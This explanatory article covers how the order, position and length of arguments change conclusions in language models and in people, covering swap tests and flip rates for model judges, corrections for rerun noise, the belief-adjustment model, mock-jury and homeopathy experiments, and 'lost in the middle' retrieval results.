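# How the order, length and position of arguments affect the conclusions of language models

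## What is an order effect and how is it measured?

An order effect is a change in a conclusion that comes only from rearranging the same material. Psychologists have studied such effects in people for about a century. They now matter for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people give these models material with more than one side, such as conflicting medical sources, rival answers to a question, both parties' submissions in a lawsuit, or thousands of comments from a public consultation. This material has to be presented in some order, which is often arbitrary, so an order effect can make the model's conclusion partly a matter of chance.

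In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked six models whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and gave them two web pages with the question. The writer of one page recommended workouts because they raise the protective kind of cholesterol and reduce harmful blood fats. The other writer said that exercise strengthens the heart but does not directly lower cholesterol. The model Qwen3-8B answered yes when the favourable page came first and no when it came second, giving its answer a probability of almost exactly 100% both times. Random sampling could not have caused the change, because the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of having it write a reply.

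Across all 920 health questions, reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were small by 2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the best systems would change their answers.

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The model reads this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so when it is given two pages, one has to come first. A primacy effect is a greater influence of what comes first, and a recency effect is a greater influence of what comes last. Position bias is a consistent tendency to favour material in a particular place, whatever it says. Qwen3-8B's conclusion matched the first page in both arrangements, which looks like primacy, but it takes many such cases to establish a bias.

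### Why order should not matter, and when it should

The standard argument comes from Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given evidence. We can write the belief as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

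Suppose two readers start with even odds on a claim and read the same two pieces of evidence, one with a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other with a ratio of 1/2. The reader who sees the favourable piece first moves to odds of 4 to 1 and then to 2 to 1. The reader who sees the unfavourable piece first moves to 1 to 2 and then to 2 to 1. After one piece, they hold different beliefs (80% and 33%), and each is right given the evidence read so far. After both pieces, they agree on 67%, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

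The argument also holds when the pieces of evidence overlap. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the second one a reader opens adds nothing, but the reader reaches the same conclusion whichever they open first. Order invariance, the property of reaching the same conclusion whatever the order of the material, is therefore a fairly weak requirement, since a reasoner can meet it without judging well how strong each piece is.

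Ordinary training scores a model on how well it predicts a text in the order its author wrote it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that this score does not directly penalize inconsistency across orders that did not appear in training. Whether a given model is order-invariant therefore has to be measured.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the order effect in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using biological hypotheses and short summaries of real experiments. They placed one strongly supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten, kept the other results neutral and in the same order, and asked for a probability each time. They then compared belief when the key result came first with the average belief when it came later. They measured the difference in decibans, which are ten times the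 base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding decibans, so ratios of 4 and 1/2, which multiply to 2, are about +6 and −3 decibans, which add to +3. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the difference was −0.03 decibans, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 it was −0.27, meaning the key result had slightly more effect in later places. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, answering without any written reasoning, it was +0.69, enough to move a belief from 50% to 54%.

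These numbers are small, which is somewhat encouraging for recent models. But the statistic averages shifts in both directions, so a model whose belief rose in half the cases and fell by a similar amount in the other half would also score near zero. The test also used neutral filler instead of setting a strong argument against a strong reply.

All of this applies only where order carries no information. Order does matter when, for example, one statement relies on another: "That study had twelve participants" means little to someone who has not yet heard of the study. It can also matter when a newer casualty report replaces an older one. If neither report is dated, their order may be the only clue to which is newer, but if both are dated, their order is irrelevant. For the same reason, *Predictable Compression Failures*, a 2025 paper on this kind of judgement, limits its theory to evidence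 whose order carries no information.

A good model should sometimes be sensitive to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled the record of a person's earlier choices 50 times and checked whether a model's prediction of the next choice changed. In one experiment, the earlier trials had no bearing on each other, so the prediction should not have changed. In another, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials produced a sequence that could never have happened, so the prediction should have changed, and it did.

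Search engines put the best match at the top, so a reader has some reason to trust the top result more. This is a fair objection to applying the Bayesian standard to search results, and models may pick up some of this trust in training. But the prompts in the cholesterol experiment gave no hint that the pages were in order of quality, so a reader who assumed they were would still be making a mistake.

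### Finding, choosing and combining

Experiments on order use three quite different tasks, and results from one often get quoted as if they settled another.

*Finding a fact* means locating the one passage that holds the answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. Tests of this kind produced the "lost in the middle" finding, that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at its ends.

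*Choosing between items* means picking the best item from a short list. The model can easily take in the whole list, and its task is to compare the items. A model judge, which is a language model used to compare or grade answers, arguments or summaries, does this when it decides which of two answers is better. Answering a multiple-choice question is a similar task.

*Combining many views* means reaching a conclusion that should depend on every item, not on a single passage. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) kept the items fixed and changed where the majority of them appeared. More than half of the plotted models did worst when the majority was in the middle.

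The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Li and colleagues moved the document containing the answer, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy in English varied by 2.7 points between the best and worst positions. When they moved the correct option among the four letters of a multiple-choice test and asked for an immediate answer, it varied by 8.1 points. To find a fact, a model only has to pick out one passage, but to combine views it has to give each passage due weight. A perfect score at finding facts is therefore weak evidence that a model will summarise a consultation fairly.

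The tasks also differ in whether they have a right answer. Li and colleagues could compare accuracy across positions because theirs did. For a contested legal question or a summary of public opinion, researchers can often check only whether the model reaches the same conclusion when the order changes.

### The swap test

The swap test is the usual way to measure an order effect when a model chooses between two items. It presents the same two items in both orders and compares the verdicts, so it needs no answer key. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two summaries cannot change which is better. A judge that changes its verdict must therefore be wrong at least once. But a judge can also pass the test and still be wrong, for example by always picking the worse summary.

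The swap should change only the order of the arguments. If a debater writes "as Debater A claimed above", that reference may be wrong once the text is moved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) left positions and opponents' names out of the AI debaters' prompts, so the researchers could swap the two sides without running the debate again. A model may also favour the answer labelled "A", which looks the same in a plain swap test as favouring the first item. Separating the two effects requires a four-way design that varies both the order and the labels.

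A swap test measures the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which swapping the order of two items changes which one wins. It also measures the share of all verdicts that go to the item shown first, which shows position bias if it differs from one half.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. It picks the same item both times in 70 pairs, whichever item is first in 24, and whichever is second in 6. The flip rate is (24 + 6) / 100, or 30%. The first position wins once in each of the 70 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 24, so it wins 70 + 48 = 118 verdicts, or 59%. If the other 30 pairs were instead split 15 and 15, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the first position would win 70 + 30 = 100 verdicts, or 50%. The first-position win rate alone would not show that order decides 30% of this judge's pairs.

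The flip rate depends on the sum of the two kinds of flip, and position bias depends on the difference between them. For example, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that Han and colleagues tested, both changed their answer on 25% of questions. Since one page in each pair was correct, the difference in accuracy between the two orders shows how the flips divide. Phi-4 went with the first page on about 22% of questions and with the last on about 3%. For Llama, the figures were about 17% and 8%.

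Counterbalancing means arranging trials so that each item appears equally often in each position. This stops a preference for one position from favouring either item in the totals, which is enough for ranking systems over thousands of comparisons. Averaging over orders is also a common remedy. Balanced totals don't help a person whose single case went the other way because of where their argument appeared.

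When there is a right answer, a swap test can also separate position bias from guessing. A judge that always picks A is right about half the time in each order, and so is one that guesses at random. But the random judge is right in both orders on 25% of pairs, while the judge that always picks A never is. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Quebec French built from pairs of sentences, reports three models that were right in both orders on only 7% to 12% of pairs. This is below the 25% expected from independent guesses, so something systematic affected their answers.

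### Noise that looks like an order effect

A model may give two different answers to exactly the same prompt. This rerun noise arises mainly because models normally pick each token partly at random, and it inflates flip rates by more than one might expect.

Suppose a model gives its more common answer with probability c and the other answer the rest of the time. Two identical runs disagree if the first gives the common answer and the second the rare one, or the reverse. Each case has probability c(1 − c), so the runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), which is 18% when c = 0.9. A swap test with one run per order would then show a flip rate of 18% even if order had no effect on the model.

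Setting the temperature (the control on randomness) to zero reduces the variation between repeated runs but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari reran four model judges ten times on identical inputs, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The suspected causes are in the servers, such as rounding differences when a machine processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not isolate them.

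Researchers can correct the flip rate for noise by rerunning each order and subtracting the average disagreement between identical reruns. Suppose a model picks a given item with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two runs in opposite orders then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals the average disagreement between identical reruns plus (p − q)². The subtraction therefore leaves (p − q)², the square of the shift that order causes. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the flip rate is 42%, of which 33 points are noise and 9 points are the order effect.

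Zarei and colleagues reran their judges on pairs of news summaries of matched length. For GPT-4o-mini, identical reruns changed 1.6% of verdicts and swapping the order of the summaries changed 45% to 47%, so almost all of the changes after a swap were order effects. For GPT-OSS-120b, reruns changed 14.9% and swapping changed 21% to 26%, so random variation between runs accounts for well over half of that judge's apparent order sensitivity.

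Correcting for noise can change how a study's results are interpreted. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide hard appeal cases after reading an argument for each party, then reversed the order of the parties. To check for noise, they also recorded how consistently each model decided the same cases without arguments. An average consistency of 92% could mean a noise level anywhere from 8%, if the model decides a few cases at random and the rest always the same way, to nearly 15%, if it is equally inconsistent on every case. The last column below applies this reasoning to four of their twenty models.

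| Judge | Verdicts that reversed with the order | Wins for the party placed first | Reversals that noise alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 28–40% |
| Mistral-Small | 35.4% | 35.3% | 12–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3–6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8–15% |

GPT-5-nano resembles the 15-and-15 judge but is less consistent. Changing the order reversed more than half of its decisions, even though the first party won almost exactly half the time. Mistral-Small reversed fewer decisions but clearly favoured the party that came second. Suttle and Lillis conclude that, for almost all their judges, reversing the order changed substantially more decisions than ordinary instability would. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it does not follow for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose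 11.2% is within the range that noise could produce. The last column may also be too low, because a model may be less steady when it sees two well-matched arguments than when it sees none. Rerunning each order with the arguments included would have settled this.

Published flip rates are also not always defined the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges, defined as the share of 50 runs that departed from the majority verdict. That is 1 − c, rather than the chance that two runs disagree, 2c(1 − c). On a two-way choice, an average of 13.6% means that two runs could disagree up to 23.5% of the time. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the figure mixes rerun noise with any order effects those judges had.

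## When does the first argument sway people, and when the last?

The order of arguments also matters to lawyers. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado compare the rules in two countries. In the UK, the defendant may make a final statement before the verdict. In the US, the government usually argues first, the defence responds, and the government then gets a rebuttal. If speaking last is an advantage, the UK rules favour the defendant and the US rules usually favour the government.

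Psychologists have found both primacy and recency in experiments, often with similar material. Most of the theory in the field is an attempt to predict which will occur.

### The law of primacy and its exceptions

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund had students read an argument for one side of a question and then an argument for the other. The side they read first influenced their final position more, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion".

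In 1946, Solomon Asch described a stranger to one group of students as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same words in reverse. Those who heard the good qualities first formed the better impression, which is a primacy effect. Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, "critical" may suggest good judgement in someone we already think intelligent, but fault-finding in someone we already think envious. A rival explanation is that people pay less attention to each successive item. The effect doesn't extend to every description of a person. When later researchers described people in pairs of contradictory sentences, undergraduates gave more weight to the second.

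By 1957 Carl Hovland, who studied persuasion at Yale, had gathered enough cases in which the last argument was more persuasive to show that the first argument does not always have the advantage. Krugman (1965) quotes his view that order has more influence on people with "relatively weak desires for understanding". But Haugtvedt and Wegener found in 1994 that order also affects people who think carefully. Those who thought hard about two opposing messages tended to side with the first, while those who thought less tended to side with the second.

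Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) tested whether timing could explain the conflict. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the material supporting the plaintiff stood together, as LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, and the defence's material formed a second block. They then varied the delay between the blocks and the delay between the second block and the questions. People favoured the side they had heard last when the blocks were a week apart and the questions came right after the second block. They favoured the side they had heard first when the blocks came back to back and the questions came a week later. Neither effect appeared when there was no delay or when there were both delays.

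The proposed explanation came from research on memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so after a week's gap the first case has faded while the second is still fresh. If both cases have had a week to fade, the second loses that advantage, and any benefit of being first can show. But Miller and Campbell also measured what people remembered, and memory did not explain the changes in opinion. Wilson and Miller tested the explanation again in 1968 with 320 students and confirmed only part of it for opinions.

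Mock trials gave equally mixed results. Some researchers found more guilty verdicts when the incriminating witnesses came first, and others found that the last evidence carried more weight, whether it was an alibi, an eyewitness or DNA. These experiments differed in when the researchers asked people for their opinion.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn made that detail central to their belief-adjustment model, which they published in full in 1992. In step-by-step judgement, people revise an opinion after each piece of evidence. In end-of-sequence judgement, they form one opinion after seeing all of it. In both cases, the model treats a person's current belief as an anchor, which new evidence pulls up or down:

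Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the belief after the k-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before it. s(xₖ) is the person's rating of that piece's strength, R is the reference point for the rating, and wₖ is the weight given to the piece. When the task is to decide whether a claim is true, R is zero and strength runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour).

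The order effect comes from the weight, which is wₖ = αSₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in favour. The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. A negative piece therefore removes a fraction of the existing belief, and a positive piece removes a fraction of the remaining doubt. Someone who strongly believes a claim is moved more by evidence against it, and less by evidence in favour, than someone who doubts it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

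Suppose someone with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) starts at 0.5 and reads one argument for a claim and one against it, each of strength 0.6.

- If the favourable argument comes first, it removes 60% of the doubt and raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8. The unfavourable one then removes 60% of 0.8, leaving 0.32.
- If the unfavourable argument comes first, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The favourable one then removes 60% of the remaining 0.8 of doubt, and the belief ends at 0.68.

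The person ends up favouring the last argument in both orders. With full sensitivity, the two results differ by the product of the arguments' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the person believed at first. Two strong opposing arguments should therefore produce a large order effect, and two weak ones hardly any.

Bayes' rule gives a different result for the same two arguments. An argument that moves a belief from 50% to 80% has a likelihood ratio of 4, and one that moves it from 50% to 20% has a ratio of 1/4. The two ratios cancel, so a Bayesian who starts at 50% ends at 50%, whichever argument comes first. The second argument would lower a Bayesian's belief by 30 points from 80%, while the person in the example drops 48 points.

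If all the evidence points the same way, the rule predicts no order effect. Two favourable arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.3 leave 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the initial doubt in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) examines this prediction for auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece.

Hogarth and Einhorn also gave a version for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as how likeable someone is. In this version, people compare each new item with their current opinion and move part of the way towards it, which amounts to averaging. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway. Two favourable items worth 0.9 and 0.6 take the opinion to 0.70 and then 0.65, so the weaker item lowers the opinion even though it is favourable. In the opposite order, they take it to 0.55 and then about 0.73. Averaging therefore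 produces a recency effect even when every item is favourable.

### How well the model fits

Bergus and colleagues (1998) asked 315 physicians to estimate the chance that a woman had an infection, first from her complaint alone and then after each of two further sets of information. The experiment is a good check on the contrast rule because they recorded the estimates at every step. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports the averages.

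| Order of information | After the complaint | After the next set | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory tests | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory tests, then history and examination | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The laboratory results lowered the estimate from 0.78 to 0.51 when they came last and from 0.67 to 0.44 when they came first. Each drop is about 34% or 35% of the belief the physicians held beforehand, as the rule requires. The history and examination fit less well, removing 33% of the doubt when they came first and 27% when they came last. If we apply Bayes' rule to the shifts that each set caused when it came first, the final estimate is about 0.58 in both orders. These are averages over many physicians, so individuals may not have reasoned in exactly this way. Still, the final estimates differed by eight points between the two orders, even though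 the physicians were working within their own profession.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues trained people to understand the task and assess each piece of evidence, but still found recency when the evidence conflicted (*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, 1993). In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned by trial and feedback to classify planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal. Their judgements still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

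Tubbs and colleagues also found that recency grew, as the model predicts, when conflicting pieces of evidence differed more in value. But this difference was the main influence on the size of the effect even when both pieces pointed the same way, where the rule for judging a claim predicts no effect. Averaging explains this more easily.

Other mechanisms also produce recency. One is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one already believes, so that each new piece of evidence dilutes everything before it. Researchers tested this in two online studies by showing people sequences of coloured beads and asking what they believed about the urn the beads came from. Recent beads had more influence, as did beads that contradicted the current belief. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* describes another mechanism using the mathematics of quantum theory, without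 assuming any quantum physics in the brain. In this account, a juror considers the prosecution and the defence from different points of view, and adopting one changes the belief the juror brings to the next. The quantum model fitted the judgements of 291 mock jurors better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of parameters. Recency on its own is therefore weak evidence for Hogarth and Einhorn's formula.

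### One judgement or many

The examples so far involve people who revise their belief after each piece of evidence. When people answer only once, Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on how long and difficult the material is.

| Material | One judgement at the end | A judgement after each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

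With short, simple material, a person who answers once can anchor on the early items and make a single adjustment for the rest. If that adjustment is too small, the early items keep too much influence. Complex material is hard to hold in mind until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn argued that people then update their opinion as they go, even if nobody asks them to, which brings back recency.

When material is long, people tire and become less sensitive to later evidence. In the worked example, suppose the second argument has only half its normal effect. If the favourable argument comes first, it still raises the belief to 0.8, but the unfavourable one then lowers it only to 0.56. In the other order, the belief falls to 0.2 and recovers only to 0.44, so the first argument now has more influence. The switch from recency to primacy happens when the second argument keeps less than 62.5% of its normal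 effect, so moderate fatigue would be enough in this case.

Qiao and Lagnado tested the prediction for complex material. They wrote a murder case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Half of the 159 participants in their first study saw the prosecution's evidence first, and half saw the defence's first. In each group, some participants rated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict after every piece of evidence, while others did so only after each set of four.

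Participants who judged every piece of evidence gave an average final probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among participants who judged whole sets of evidence, Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect on probabilities or verdicts. They classify the case as complex, so Hogarth and Einhorn would have expected recency in both groups.

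Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole set build a story to make sense of it, and that the story depends little on the order of its parts. This may be right, but the finding of no order effect is uncertain. The test statistics imply a difference of about 5 points between the orders for the whole-set group, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way. The study therefore cannot rule out an effect of 10 points, which would matter a good deal to a defendant. The whole-set group also gave an opinion halfway through, so they did not judge only at the end of the sequence.

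In the second study, 95 new participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. Among the 93 analysed, average guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, again not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appears only when people take the final set of evidence one piece at a time. The result gives this some support, but the small remaining gap is in the direction of recency, and the margin is about as wide as in the first study.

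Participants also rated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. In the step-by-step group, each new probability of guilt was generally close to what Bayes' rule gives from the person's own previous belief and ratings. If those ratings had been the same in both orders and people had followed the rule exactly, order could not have mattered. So either the order changed how strong the evidence seemed, or small departures from the rule accumulated over the eight steps. People who judged whole sets showed no clear order effect, but their judgements did not always follow from their own ratings, and they departed further from Bayes' rule in one order. When the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50, where their ratings implied 0.63.

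In nearly all these designs, each participant sees only one order, because a person who has already read a case cannot come to it fresh. Researchers therefore cannot run a swap test on an individual. They can only compare group averages, in which opposite shifts cancel out and so can go undetected.

### When the question creates the effect

Three recent experiments on homeopathy separate the order of the material from the timing of the questions. All 1,124 participants believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Most read two short texts, one describing individual studies that supported homeopathy and one explaining the scientific consensus that it is no better than a placebo. After each text in the first two experiments, all the readers rated how trustworthy the science on homeopathy was.

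Reading the supportive studies first and the consensus last made people more likely to give up their belief in homeopathy. In the first experiment, the share who said afterwards that it does not work was 16 percentage points higher than in the opposite order, and in the second it was 15 points higher. In the third experiment, the researchers left out the ratings for some groups. The gap was 18 points in the groups with ratings, but in those without, it was 3 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

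The researchers favour an explanation based on consistency. A believer who has just read about favourable studies tends to rate the science as trustworthy. If the same science then contradicts the belief, dismissing it would mean going back on that rating. Believers who read the consensus first can call the science untrustworthy from the start. A simpler explanation, from the belief-adjustment model, is that the question in the middle makes people stop and update, which turns end-of-sequence judgement into step-by-step judgement. Both explanations predict the result, so the experiment can't show which is right. With only about 100 people in each condition, it could also have missed a modest order effect without the ratings.

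An economics experiment suggests something similar, though consistency was not at issue in it. People who received good and bad news together gave estimates that were, on average, very close to the correct Bayesian figure. Those who received the news in sequence gave estimates above or below that figure, depending on which piece came first.

### Where readers expect the important argument

All of these accounts treat order effects as a by-product of how people store and combine information. Igou and Bless (2003), in *Inferring the importance of arguments*, propose that order effects also come from the ordinary rules of conversation. Listeners know that speakers don't arrange their points at random, so they take an argument's position as a sign of how important the speaker thinks it is. They expect the most important argument at the beginning of a message that argues only one side, and at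 the end of a message that presents both.

In three studies, Igou and Bless found that arguments had the most influence where people expected the important ones to be. The effect disappeared when they gave people reason to doubt that the order meant anything. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, give the example of telling readers that the order was random. Fading memory or tiredness can't easily explain this, since telling readers that the order is random changes neither.

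On this account, a reader who responds to order may be making a reasonable inference. The inference is mistaken when the order has another cause, such as court rules or the time at which comments arrived. The account also implies that the same reader can favour the first argument in one kind of message and the last in another, so there may be no useful answer to which of the two people favour in general.

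Moving an argument also changes which arguments are next to it, an effect that Linne and colleagues studied. They gave 206 people four arguments about abolishing cash and asked for their attitude on a scale from 1 to 7. Some people read one argument against abolition, followed by three that ranged from neutral to strongly in favour. Their average attitude was 4.43 when the strongest favourable argument came directly after the opposing one, and 3.83 when the neutral argument came directly after it and the strongest came last. Linne and colleagues attribute the difference to contrast, since a strong argument stands out more next to an opposing one.

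The effect in the opposite direction was much weaker. When the first argument favoured abolition, attitudes averaged 4.02 if the strongest opposing argument came next, compared with 4.14 if the neutral one did. The theory predicted that placing the strongest opposing argument second would produce the most negative attitudes, but people who read only arguments against abolition were more negative, at 3.67 and 3.75. Overall, the predicted pattern explained about 2% of the variation in attitudes. Neighbouring arguments may well matter, but this experiment is weak evidence for advice on how to arrange a speech.

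### Readers that answer once and readers that revise

This work best supports the prediction that a reader who revises an opinion after each short piece of conflicting evidence will lean towards the last piece. The evidence is less settled for a reader who answers once at the end. The belief-adjustment model predicts that either the first or the last piece will have more influence, depending on the material, while the recent experiments found little or no effect of order on average.

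The same distinction applies to how people use language models. A user can give a model a whole set of arguments and ask for one verdict, or ask it to update its verdict after each argument. A system that summarises comments in batches and carries a running summary forward also works step by step, even if its users see only the final text. Even when asked for a single answer, a model that writes out its reasoning may go through the arguments one at a time and adjust its view as it goes. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to form a similar running opinion when material is complex.

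The comparison with people has limits, because a model doesn't get tired or forget the first speech over a week. The small models that judged pairs of health web pages answered only once, and reversing the pages still changed many of their answers. Asking for a single answer is therefore not enough to stop order from affecting a model's conclusion. The test doesn't show that models are more sensitive to order than people, because it counted changes in individual answers, which the human experiments could not observe.

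Asking a model for a probability after every argument gives the researcher more data, but the homeopathy experiments suggest that it may also create the order effect the researcher wants to measure. If people will ask the model for a single verdict, the researcher should too. Igou and Bless's studies suggest also stating in the prompt that the order is random. If the order effect then shrinks, the model was probably treating position as a sign of importance, as the readers in those studies did.

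## Do models still overlook the middle of a long input?

Language models became known in 2023 for overlooking the middle of a long input. The better recent models mostly no longer do this, at least when the task is to find a single fact, but some smaller models still do worse in the middle. People often confuse this with two other problems. Models may use information anywhere in the input less well as the input grows, and they may miss a passage that shares no words with the question.

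### The 2023 experiments

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the closest matches that a search system found among passages that lacked the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and checked whether the model's reply contained a correct answer. They also asked the questions with only that passage, and with no passages to see what the models already knew.

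These are the percentages of correct answers with twenty passages, for four models that are all long outdated:

| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
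| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

The U-shaped curve became well known through tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than when it was given no passages. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer context windows did almost exactly as well as the originals, so a longer window did not help them use the text better. GPT-4 scored higher on a sample of 500 questions, but its curve had the same shape.

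Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct had much shallower curves. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points with the position of the right passage. Adding nineteen other passages lowered its accuracy much more, from 76% with the right passage alone to at most 60%, wherever the right passage was.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models simply trusted the top of the list, as readers of search results have some reason to do. They shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, much as Igou and Bless's work on people would suggest. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came elsewhere, but the U shape remained, so trust in the ranking explains only a small part of the effect.

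In a second task, the models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random codes with no meaning and had to return the code paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair it needed was at the worst position in the list of 300. The same model scored 100% when the researchers put the given code before the list as well as after it. Repeating the question this way made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so success at matching codes didn't carry over even to another retrieval task.

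### How newer models do

When Li and colleagues reused the twenty-document design in 2026, GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Most of the models tested still did slightly better when the answer was near the start or end of the input. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Li and colleagues chose the other documents randomly, which makes them easier to rule out than near matches. But 2.1 points is only about ten of the 500 questions, so the remaining gap may be partly due to chance.

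Twenty short documents fill a tiny part of a modern context window. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested four models on Balzac's novels at ten input lengths, up to the maximum each could take. The test inserted a paragraph about the characters at ten depths, using invented facts so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the books. Gemini 2.5 Flash (limit of a million tokens) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (128,000) found nearly all the stated facts at every depth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve, and it correctly answered only about half of the questions that required an inference when the facts were in the middle.

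These models belong to roughly the same generation, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will be equally accurate wherever the answer appears. Small models that people can run themselves are a particular concern. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025), Mistral-7B answered 72.5% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first of twenty documents, 60.7% when it was in the tenth and 64.9% when it was in the last.

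Training can reduce the weakness. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on longer texts. At first the model did worst on facts between 30% and 80% of the way through the input, but this gap shrank substantially with more training. That fits Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, which found that the kinds of recall a model is trained on help produce the curve.

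Even a model that uses the middle of a long input poorly gets some benefit from it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises the idea that this weakness makes the middle the right part to cut when a text is too long. *LooGLE v2* (2025) provides some evidence that the middle helps. The researchers kept the beginning and end of long documents and removed different amounts from the middle. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0 when it received 16,000 tokens and 24.2 when it received 128,000. Both scores are low, but the model would not have improved if it had ignored the middle.

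### What happens near the context limit

Some researchers who tested inputs of around 100,000 tokens found no drop in performance when the relevant material was in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They put a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant filler, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. The six open models they tested dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

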